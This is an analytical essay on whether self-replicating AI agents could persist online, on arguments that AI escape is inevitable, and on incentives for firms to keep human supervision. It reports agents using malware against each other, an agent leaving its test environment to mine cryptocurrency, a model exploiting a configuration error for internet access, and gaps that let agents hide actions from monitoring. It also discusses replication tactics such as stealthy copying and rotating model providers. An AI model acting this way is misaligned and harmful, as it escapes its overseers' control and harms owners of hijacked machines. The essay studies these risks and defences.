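An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 used a task closer to ordinary work. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, that had to translate one shared program into another programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and they used self-replicating malware against each other. Anthropic says it designed the test to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real deployments. The agents released software that copied itself, which is easier than copying an agent and its model. Still, they adopted spreading as a subgoal because it helped with an everyday task, as Omohundro's argument predicts.

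Air and colleagues acknowledge that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. This hardly matters for a deliberate release, because a person can supply the motive in a single prompt, as the researchers did. An accidental release would require an agent that adopted the goal by itself and could carry it out, and no experiment has shown both in the same agent. Anthropic said when it published its October report that it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator.

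## Whether self-replicating agents could survive on the internet

In the main replication experiments, nobody tried to remove the copies. On the internet, owners replace their machines, providers cut off infected customers, and cloud companies close accounts they suspect of fraud. Agents can survive there without human help only if they make new copies at least as fast as people destroy old ones.

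### The balance between copying and removal

Suppose each copy of an agent makes another every 1.5 days on average, and defenders remove it after an average of T days. If both happen at random and at a constant rate (a birth-death model), the average number of successors per copy is:

T / 1.5

If removal takes one day, each copy makes 0.67 new copies on average, and the line soon dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 3 copies, including the first. If removal takes three days, each copy makes two new copies on average, and the population doubles about every two days.

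Early survival depends partly on luck, because defenders may find the first few copies before they multiply. Even when copies leave two successors on average, the line started by a single copy dies out half the time. The chance that the lines from ten separate copies all die out is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. A person who keeps releasing copies will therefore almost certainly start a lasting population if removal is slow enough, but will never start one if it is too fast.

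A delay of 1.5 days is plausible for cheap devices, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that Anthropic tested would need 28 to 51 hours just to set itself up on one. Zhou and Freeman (2026) say in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the report on those experiments, that a population of agents on such devices might take days to double. That gives defenders far more time than an ordinary worm does, but only if someone is monitoring the devices, and few people check their TV boxes for intruders.

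A small number of neglected devices can sustain a population of agents. Suppose defenders clean 90 percent of devices after one day on average, but take 30 days to clean the other 10 percent. The average is then 3.9 days, so each copy leaves an average of 2.6 successors. A population that starts from one copy would still die out 83 percent of the time, because that copy would probably start on a device that is cleaned quickly. If it started from ten copies, it would die out only 16 percent of the time.

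Some devices stay vulnerable for as long as people use them. Schneier told Scripps News that the only way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

The population also runs short of targets as it grows. If each copy leaves two successors at first, growth stops once half the suitable devices are infected, and the population can stay at that level as long as cleaned devices can be infected again. If defenders also fix the weakness on each device they clean, the worm eventually runs out of devices to infect. Stopping an agent this way is much harder if it can switch to another weakness, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did.

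An agent could also copy itself more slowly to avoid attention. If copying half as often tripled the time before anyone noticed, each copy would leave 1.5 times as many successors. Google's analysts say the AI attack software they observed instead "trade[s] stealth for velocity" and leaves traces that make it easier to catch, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). They expect it to become stealthier.

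### Earning computing power

An agent can pay for computing power or take it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, argues in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that nobody could unplug an agent that did either, because it would be paying for its own service or the people paying would not know it was there. This is too strong, because a cloud company can close a paying customer's account, though it first needs a reason to suspect that customer.

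Two years earlier, the security researcher Chris Rohlf examined both methods in *AI Replication* (2024). He lists honest jobs that an agent could do almost anonymously, such as freelance writing, programming and finding security flaws for a reward. A single reward can be tens of thousands of dollars, enough for months of computing. Rohlf thought such work would probably keep an agent running and copying itself, but would not pay for training new models. An agent short of money could also run a less accurate version of its model to make its savings last.

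In an early test in 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety firm Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run vending machines in Anthropic's offices. It lost money, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, partly because employees kept tricking it. One got $200 by claiming that Claudius had promised a discount. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about what agents can earn now. But customers would have even more reason to cheat an agent without an owner, since it could not take them to court.

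Agents that earn enough to cover their costs will still die out if they make, on average, less than one copy each before being shut down. Suppose an agent pays $50 a day for a server and earns $80, and setting up a copy costs $300. It can afford a copy every 10 days. If cloud companies close its accounts after an average of 20 days, it leaves an average of two copies. If competition pushes its earnings down to $60 a day, it can afford a copy only every 30 days and leaves an average of 0.67. A 25 percent fall in income would therefore make a growing population shrink until it died out, even though each agent still made a profit every day.

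### Whether company-run agents would undercut the rest

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an open-weight agent, told to earn as much as possible, can cover its computing costs and make a modest profit. If running the agent earned more than other investments of similar risk, people would start huge numbers of such agents. The post puts the chance of something vaguely like this happening in the next few years at about 35 percent.

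At first these agents would run unsupervised but depend on willing operators. The post argues that they would still be hard to stop, because they could back themselves up on any computer powerful enough to run them. An agent whose owner went to prison might even multiply faster, since it could spend the owner's share of the profit on making more copies of itself.

One reply to the post says that an independent agent could not stay in business. Companies can run the same model more cheaply because they buy computing power and electricity in bulk, and they already have customers. If a company can run the agent in the example for $30 a day, it can profitably charge $45 for a day's work. The independent agent would lose $5 a day at that price. An excellent model would not help the agent, because the company could use it too.

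This is a strong objection to the claim that agents could support themselves through honest work. If it is right, the profits that lead people to start such agents would shrink as more people started them. Independent agents might still find work that companies turn down, but probably not enough to support a large population.

Another commenter points out that legitimate automated businesses would not use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware. Rohlf puts the average ransom payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to run more than 270 of the agents in the example for a year. Most attempts earn nothing, though, and crime attracts investigators who can seize the money. Rohlf notes that the threat of arrest, which deters some human criminals, would probably not deter an agent.

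The reply anticipates this and says that cartels and intelligence agencies would corner the criminal market, with the same advantages of scale. But criminal organisations could not compete with independent agents by charging less, because ransom victims don't choose their attacker the way customers can choose the cheapest bookkeeper. They could compete by reaching the easiest victims first. Undercutting therefore gives much less protection against agents that live on crime, and better computer security gives more.

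### Taking computing power

An agent that steals computing power does not pay for it, so cheaper rivals cannot put it out of business. The amount it can steal depends on how closely the owner monitors the machines.

Cheap household devices are poorly secured, but they provide little computing power. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked machines), infected more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of Anthropic's report, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of a small model. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, renting the same computing power would cost about $2,900 a day.

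Stolen cloud accounts provide far more computing power than hijacked television boxes, but usually not for long, because a huge bill attracts more attention than a slow device. Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 in which attackers used victims' accounts to run AI models. Help Net Security reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. In one case, a botnet made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the victim's credentials stopped working.

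A third possibility is for an agent to break into servers with powerful GPUs and run the model there. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Palisade's agents copied themselves between GPU servers, but only servers the researchers had prepared.

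Criminals have already built an agent meant to fund itself through theft. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI system and attracted an agent, which Symantec named Skynet. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* explains that the agent looked for exposed AI systems, stole passwords and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec concluded that each break-in could fund the next, with the victims paying for the computing.

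Skynet still had operators, who wrote its instructions and would collect any proceeds. Symantec did not say how many victims Skynet had compromised, so the case is much better evidence that criminals want self-funding agents than that such agents work. An agent might also start earning money without being told to. In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that left its test environment and generated cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science.

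Providers of commercial AI models can cut off an agent that uses their models instead of running its own. The agent can reduce that risk by using models from several providers. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes malware that consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each action and can continue if it loses access to one of them.

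### METR's threat model

In November 2024, METR described a threat model it called "rogue replication", in which agents outside human control obtain computing power, multiply and evade attempts to shut them down. The forum post *algorithmic perfection* interprets METR as saying that rogue replication requires a model with a 50 percent time horizon of at least 40 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025, so if horizons keep doubling every four months, the best models would reach 40 hours around November 2026. But time horizons are a poor measure of whether an agent could survive, because they come from tasks such as programming, in which nobody is hunting for the agent. Opus 4.5's weights are also private, so copies of it could not leave Anthropic's servers unless somebody stole the weights.

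Evidence since 2024 has made the copying stage of this scenario much more plausible. The models that AISI tested in 2025 struggled to set up copies of themselves, but a year later agents had copied themselves through several generations in laboratories. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) called the worm built by Guan and colleagues a "self-sufficient virus", although in its main trials the worm relied on GPUs that the researchers provided.

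These experiments add little evidence about whether agents could evade shutdown, because nobody defended the machines. However, agents might now find it easier to get access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that underground shops resell stolen access, so an agent with some cryptocurrency might be able to buy it instead of stealing it.

### How long worms and botnets last

Worms and botnets are the closest precedent for self-replicating agents, because they survive on machines whose owners don't want them there. Botnets have existed since the early days of the internet and are still around, according to The Korea Times. Individual botnets have been much easier to suppress than botnets as a whole.

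Rohlf writes that worms which spread across the whole internet were common until the 2010s. Some early ones reached more than a tenth of all connected machines within hours. He gives several reasons for their decline:

- Spies and criminals began to save valuable flaws for quiet attacks.
- Security features made many flaws harder to exploit, and companies installed patches faster.
- Machines on the internet came to run more varied software, so one flaw no longer worked on most of them.
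- Defenders got better at detecting worms and at redirecting infected machines' messages to servers the defenders controlled.

AI could weaken some of these defences. The variety of machines is less of an obstacle to an agent that can work out how to attack an unfamiliar one, and flaws become less scarce if agents can find them easily. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 attacks in August 2026 that used flaws with no available patch, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Faster patching and better detection would still work against an agent.

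The Russian-language article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that internet providers isolated infected networks and, within 14 days, cleared 92 percent of infections from Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras and routers. If the removal rate was constant, an infection lasted about 5.5 days on average. An agent that copied itself every 1.5 days could make about 3.7 copies in that time, so removal at that pace would be too slow to stop it from spreading.

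But providers can act before a device is clean by restricting the infected customer to a short list of safe websites, a method that worked very well against Mirai, according to Engadget. In the birth-death model, a copy that can no longer reach other devices is equivalent to one that has been removed, even if it stays on the television box for years. Providers could stop the population from growing if they isolated devices within 1.5 days on average.

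Insecure devices remained after Mirai infections were cleared, and Kimwolf spread across millions of them nearly a decade later. Centrum.cz reports that some of the boxes it exploited had shipped with a debugging port open, so anyone who could reach the port could connect without proper authentication. Britain now bans easily guessed default passwords on such devices, which makes new devices safer but doesn't protect older ones still in use, such as a router bought in 2015.

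Conventional botnets also depend on people to adapt them. If the operators lose interest or the police arrest them, the software stops changing and patches gradually close the holes it exploits. An agent that could maintain itself would not have this weakness, which is the best reason to expect it to outlast Mirai. Bailey, the botnet researcher who disputed Anthropic's use of "self-replicating", told Engadget that even misbehaving agents would struggle against well-secured devices. He recommends the same defences as before: patches, isolation and good passwords.

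### The comparison with invasive species

In the TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Perrigo (2026) suggests that invasive species can help people understand the risks of an AI escape. He takes the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that such an escape could happen soon.

The comparison with invasive species works well for the early stages of an agent's spread. Most species that people carry to a new place never establish themselves, and repeated introductions improve their chances, just as ten starting copies of an agent do much better than one. Removing a few rats from a ship is far easier than removing them from an island. The comparison also shows that an invader can do great damage without being intelligent or hostile.

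The comparison with rats on an island works less well for the resources agents need. Rats find food that nobody has to supply, whereas agents need electricity, chips and network connections that people maintain. A device maker can also sometimes send a patch to a million machines overnight, but nobody can make every bird on an island resistant to rats. Even so, people would not switch off the whole internet to get rid of a worm, so they have less control over the agents' environment in practice than in theory.

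Invasive species often flourish because they have left their natural enemies behind, but self-replicating agents would face enemies immediately. An agent would have to protect the machines it ran on from rival attackers as well as from the machines' owners. The server on which Google's analysts found an automated attack system also held scripts for removing tools that rival attackers had planted.

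### Which conditions hold today

Self-replicating agents might rent or steal computing power, but neither method has been shown to sustain them. An agent that rents servers must earn more than its rent and keep its accounts open long enough to pay for a copy. Criminals' agents come closest to doing this, but people run them and take the money. An agent that steals GPU time needs a steady supply of poorly defended GPU servers, and nobody has shown that enough of them exist.

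Cheap devices are plentiful, and many stay vulnerable for years. But no model is yet both small enough to run on them and able to complete the whole process of self-replication, which Tom's Hardware calls a central constraint of Anthropic's research. This limit seems likely to change first, because small models keep improving. The model would also have to get past real passwords and copy itself before providers isolated the device. One commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicts that the first self-replicating worm based on a language model will appear outside a laboratory by July 2027.

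Zhou and Freeman are less sure what form such agents will take. In their report, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they imagine a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a model that breaks into data centres, or one that scams people for computing credits. They recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

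The slime mold is the most plausible of the three because it needs neither customers nor valuable servers, but it would also be the weakest. A population the size of Kimwolf would have the computing power of about 40 chips. It could still knock websites offline, as Mirai did, but that is far less than hijacking "the entire internet", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI might be able to do within a year. To gain much more computing power, the slime mold would have to break into machines whose owners would notice the loss.

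## Whether strong pressure makes an outcome inevitable

Pressure towards an outcome does not guarantee it. A river can press against a dam for a century without breaking through, if engineers built the dam well and keep repairing it. Businesses, armies and criminals may all have reasons to take risks with AI agents, but showing that autonomous agents are inevitable requires a further argument that people's resistance must eventually fail. The simplest such argument is that people would have to resist forever.

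### The argument from time

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a self-sustaining agent establishes itself on the internet. The chance that this happens at least once in n years is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 40 percent after 10 years, 92 percent after 50 and 99.4 percent after 100. The probability rises over time because defenders fail if an agent succeeds in even one year.

This calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes. If it starts at 5 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 4.5 percent in the second year and 4.05 percent in the third, the chance that the event never happens is:

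0.95 × 0.955 × 0.9595 × … ≈ 0.60

Waiting longer makes little difference, because 36 of the 40 percentage points of risk fall in the first 20 years.

An event that is not certain in any single year is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Chances that start at 5 percent and shrink by a tenth each year add up to 0.5, so the event might never happen. If the chance were instead 5 percent divided by the number of the year (2.5 percent in the second year, 1.67 percent in the third), the total would be infinite and the event would be certain, but it would take more than 500,000 years for the chance that it had happened to pass 50 percent.

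Anyone who argues from time therefore has to show that the risk will not fall fast enough. It is probably rising now, because small models are improving and nobody can recall the open-weight models already published. That is a good reason to worry about the next ten years, but a weak basis for predicting the risk in 2060, when most of today's insecure devices will be gone. The risk probably won't fall to zero, since somebody may always be careless or malicious enough to release an agent. If it fell by a tenth each year until it reached 0.5 percent and then stayed there, the total risk would take about 440 years to reach 92 percent, instead of 50.

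A figure of 5 percent may also reflect doubt about whether the event is possible at all. An expert might think there is a 50 percent chance that such agents cannot survive on the internet, and that if they can, they have a 10 percent chance of establishing themselves each year. The expert's estimate would then be 5 percent for the first year and just under 50 percent for the first 50 years, and it would stay below 50 percent over any longer period.

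Time can help the defenders too. If each year brings a 5 percent chance of an escape and a 10 percent chance that people find a permanent safeguard, the escape comes first only about a third of the time.

### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that there can be no permanent safeguard against artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Remmelt Ellen has explained and defended Landry's argument on AI safety forums, calling it "substrate-needs convergence". A system's substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as chips and power lines. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, claims that AGI would gradually change under strong evolutionary pressure to expand, until the Earth was uninhabitable for biological life.

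Omohundro's drives arise inside an agent, which works out that a second computer would help it reach its goal. Landry and Ellen are concerned with selection from outside, which requires no such reasoning. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced machine system makes, repairs and replaces all its own parts without people.
2. These parts vary, because the system learns new code and redesigns its hardware.
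3. Parts that happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last and multiply become more common, even if no AI intends this.
4. The conditions that suit machines are deadly to living things.
5. No method of control can detect and correct all these effects for as long as the system exists.

The self-sufficiency in premise 1 is far beyond anything in the replication experiments. A worm running on stolen computers still depends on power stations and chip factories that people run. The theory therefore predicts what would happen once AI systems could run an industrial economy by themselves, but it cannot explain how they would get out of human control.

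One critic questioned whether the parts would have to vary. If a machine miscopies one bit in a million, it can keep three copies of everything and use the majority value for each bit, which cuts the error rate to about three in a trillion. With five copies, the rate falls to one in 100,000 trillion. A system could therefore preserve its original design almost perfectly, leaving natural selection nothing to act on. But a system that keeps learning and redesigning itself creates variation on purpose, which error correction does not prevent.

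Another critic accepted that the theory might be true eventually, but asked how long it would take. "Eventually" could mean hundreds of years or tens of thousands, depending on how much faster the harmful parts multiply. If a harmful kind of part multiplied 10 percent faster than the others and the system replaced its parts every five years, that kind would take about 725 years to grow from one in a million parts to half of them. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, it would take about 69,000 years.

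Premise 4 also requires more than machines having different needs from humans. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 degrees Celsius, but people live safely near factories that do it. Machines would make the whole planet deadly only if they spread almost without limit. One critic suggested that a more intelligent species can restrain itself, citing India, where the Hindu majority has never accepted killing cattle for meat. A defender of the theory replied that examples from human society leave out essential parts of the argument, which is about self-sufficient machines. That is fair, but the example does show that competition need not remove every restraint that puts people at a disadvantage, even over many centuries.

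Most of the disagreement is about control. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, calls any form of external alignment "strictly impossible" in the long term. External alignment means giving the machines a reason to spare people, such as trade. Landry expects it to fail once people have nothing the machines need. One reader objected that this only restates the usual alignment problem, because developers would try to build AI that cares about people whether or not people are useful to it.

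Landry argues that built-in controls must fail too, since no controller can predict, detect and correct everything a complex system does to the world. He also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in some particular way. But engineers don't have to judge every possible program, because they can prove that one program is safe and refuse to run any they cannot check, as Omohundro proposed. Such proofs are much harder to extend from a program's code to its effects on rivers or the atmosphere, so this reply does not refute Landry's broader point about prediction.

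Control does not have to be perfect, however, because even a small penalty can make a variant with a slight advantage die out. Landry is right that people would have to do this for every harmful trait, for as long as the system existed. But whether correction keeps up with selection depends on how fast each works, and nobody can settle that by logic alone. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* reports that some researchers consider the theory provable, but itself argues only that it is plausible.

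Even in its strongest form, the theory describes what would follow if people built AGI and let it keep running. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it, which is useful advice only if people can choose not to. The theory is therefore an argument for prevention and gives no reason to think prevention must fail.

### From "another will" to human extinction

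Forum writers often claim inevitability with much less argument. A. Nobody, in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, writes that AGI will escape human control and that "the question isn't if this happens, but when". The main reason given is competition. If one company refuses to remove its safety limits, another will remove its own, and if one government slows down, another will speed up.

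In the post, A. Nobody does consider how people might stop this, but calls a worldwide ban "highly unlikely" and the hope that a few powerful people will recognise the danger "possible but unreliable", and concludes that there is no realistic way to stop AGI. If the ban had a 5 percent chance of working and the powerful people a 10 percent chance, at least one would work about 15 percent of the time. That chance is low, but still too high to justify "not if, but when". The post also lists seven steps to human extinction. Even if each step were 90 percent likely once the previous one had happened, all seven would happen 48 percent of the time.

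The claim that "another will" is good evidence that at least one developer will release an agent that nobody can control, but not that most will. If each of 100 developers has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing such an agent, the chance that at least one does so is 99.4 percent. But on average only five would, and the chance that most would is practically zero. The other 95 would still have their own AI systems, which they could use to find and remove the escaped agents.

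With more developers, it is more likely that one of them is reckless, but a reckless developer's agent also has more rivals to overcome. However, A. Nobody assumes that an escaped agent would be far more intelligent than humans and never explains why only escaped agents would be.

### Whether technology follows a fixed course

A more careful case for inevitability comes from the history of inventions. It belongs to the tradition of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, so people have little control over either.

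Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that autonomous agents that fully replace human workers "will inevitably be created". They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that people can put barriers in its way but can only delay its arrival.

People who think strong pressure makes an outcome inevitable point out that different people tend to invent the same things. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found that the Aztecs also had irrigation, bureaucracies and street grids, after more than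 10,000 years of separate development.

Barnett and colleagues also discuss two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. The United States could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job for a similar price, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. They argue that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so we can learn little from a single generation of restraint. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

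In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that nobody could refute this claim, because its defenders can say that any technology people developed offered an overwhelming advantage and any they didn't develop lacked one. He is right unless somebody measures the advantage beforehand. For agents, that would mean estimating how much a firm gains by removing supervision, which varies a great deal between tasks.

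Drago also points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though they built excellent roads. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but he notes that people can push wheelbarrows. In his other main example, governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. If he is right, whether a substitute exists depends partly on choice, so Barnett and colleagues cannot treat it as a fixed condition. *No True Scotland* similarly argues from a collection of premodern cases that technology could have developed in more ways than people tend to assume.

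Simultaneous discoveries show mainly that one inventor's refusal rarely stops an invention. They are also a biased sample, because an invention that nobody made leaves no patents to compare. And they concern only whether someone can build a thing. The wheeled toys show that this is different from whether, or how, a society uses it.

The argument is weakest on AI. Barnett and colleagues write that agents which replace people "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", which treats a likely advantage as if it made the outcome certain. They then conclude that machines will eventually do virtually all human jobs. Their example is a robot that cleans a room without help, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. That is a good reason to expect unsupervised agents, but the robots' owner can still switch them off.

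Historians of technology have mostly rejected determinism, the idea that tools drive change and humans merely react. Perspectives on History (2014), the magazine of the American Historical Association, says that most research in the field undermines this idea. It argues that technology has human causes and would otherwise have no history. The debate goes back at least to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) collects thirteen essays on the question.

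### How competition narrows choice

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. He thinks the historians' conclusion comes partly from their methods. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find that people were in charge, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon before anyone can explain why, an observation that is correct but still needs a mechanism.

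Dafoe agrees with critics of determinism that technology merely opens a door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, if one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, its rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 an American fleet of steamships arrived, demonstrated its cannon and demanded trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan had a real choice, but only while stronger countries left it alone.

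The example supports a weaker claim than inevitability. Japan held out for two centuries, partly because it was an island and hard to invade. The pressure on Japan also came from outside. If every major power agreed to limit a technology, there would be no outside power strong enough to punish them, although one of them might break the agreement. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, makes a related objection to Barnett and colleagues. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks they ignore the possibility that it will become more so.

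Dafoe's mechanism also works only if the group that adopts a technology gains from it. Competition could therefore force reluctant firms to use unsupervised agents, but not self-sustaining agents, which earn their owners nothing. Competition would directly favour self-sustaining agents only if the agents themselves were the competitors, or if a state wanted a cyber "dead hand" that could retaliate after its leadership was destroyed.

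### Predictions that people make come true

Some critics object mainly to the effects of claiming that an outcome is inevitable. Schneider, in *Shells and peripherals*, quotes the historian Leo Marx, who wrote in 2010 that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen". Leo Marx thought that treating technology as a force of its own relieves citizens of difficult decisions. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic side to determinism, since people have no reason to vote on something they consider unavoidable.

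Drago thinks the claim also excuses those who build the technology. He points out that Mechanize is recruiting, and argues that nobody needs to work for an inevitable outcome. But a person can consistently try to speed up something that would happen anyway. Barnett and colleagues say they want to hasten full automation because they expect it to bring huge benefits, such as medical cures. If effort can change the date, though, those who fear the outcome have an equally good reason to delay it, since a delay gives them time to build defences.

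Sometimes an outcome depends on what people expect others to do. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to keep a safeguard. If both keep it, each gains $10 million because customers trust the industry more. If only one keeps it, that company loses $5 million in sales. A company that removes it gains and loses nothing. Keeping the safeguard is therefore the better choice for a company that thinks the chance of its rival keeping it is above one in three. If an expert convinces both companies that the chance is only 20 percent, both remove it, as the expert said they probably would.

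With slightly different numbers, no prediction, even an optimistic one, would change the company's choice. If a company could gain $12 million by removing the safeguard while its rival kept it, removing it would be more profitable whatever the rival did. A law that fined the company more than $2 million for removing the safeguard would make keeping it more profitable if the rival kept it too.

Dafoe answers the general charge by saying that people who want to shape history should be realistic about what is possible. They should put their effort where it can have a lasting effect, because elsewhere competition would cancel it out. This advice is sensible, but it depends on knowing which situation one is in. An expert who tells the two companies in the first example that resistance is useless is giving them bad advice, and they may never find out, because the safeguard will disappear as the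 expert predicted.

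## Whether companies and governments can resist the pressure

A company that expects its rivals to stop supervising their AI agents may stop too, even if it would rather not. Whether trust can prevent this depends on what each company would gain by breaking it. The table uses the earlier example of two companies, with human supervision as the safeguard. It gives one company's gain in millions of dollars, and its rival has the same choices and figures.

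| | Rival keeps supervision | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supervision | 10 | −5 |
| Drop it (assurance game) | 0 | 0 |
| Drop it (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company earns more by dropping supervision whatever its rival does, so both companies drop it and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if both had kept it. In an assurance game, a company does best by copying its rival, and it keeps supervision if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

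The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will keep supervision. Suppose it has four, and keeping supervision benefits it only if they all do the same. If each is 75 percent likely to keep it, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 32 percent, which is too low for the company to rely on.

Companies usually compete for years, though, which can give them a reason to keep supervision even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company supervises its agents only as long as its rival does. A company that drops supervision then earns $12 million once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps it earns $10 million every round. Keeping it is better if the chance of another round is always above one in six. But this incentive would disappear if a company could win the whole market in one round without supervision, because there would be no later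 rounds.

### What inspections, fines and liability change

Inspections can be enough to keep companies supervising their agents in an assurance game, because a company that can see its rival doing so has no reason to stop. They don't work by themselves in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows its rival has kept supervision can still earn $12 million instead of $10 million by dropping its own.

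Inspections work only if somebody punishes violations. Suppose inspectors catch one violation in four and the fine is $12 million, so a violation costs $3 million on average. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a company does better to keep supervising its agents if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If the fine is above $20 million, a company does better to keep supervising whatever its rival does.

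Liability works like a fine that depends on the damage. If dropping supervision causes $6 million of damage to outsiders and the company must pay all of it, the company will keep supervision whatever its rival does. If it must pay only a fifth, it is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Liability is also a much weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, and it hardly deters someone who releases an agent anonymously.

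Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI regulations. But he does not think liability is enough without regulation. The blogger thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

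These endorsements are weak evidence of restraint. A company in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rivals to slow down even if it plans to carry on, so it would make the same endorsement either way. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security, had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The company resumed training on 1 October, less than a month after pausing it.

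On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI paused in response to an incident, but Amodei said that Anthropic's pause was not prompted by one. On 30 November he announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called this "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, Anthropic would lose about half its lead.

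The real cost is probably lower. The UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research projects at Anthropic continued and will make up for some of the delay. It cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that slowing down suits the companies because each new model costs much more than the last. If he is right, the companies would benefit from slowing down together, which would make an agreement easier to keep.

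Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, eleven days after the company had sold shares to the public. But a stockbroker also recommended the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence that markets reward caution.

Amodei thinks competition can also encourage companies to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep supervision whatever its rival did only if better recruits were worth more than $5 million to it. As thezvi points out, Anthropic also has to build highly capable models to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to build them too.

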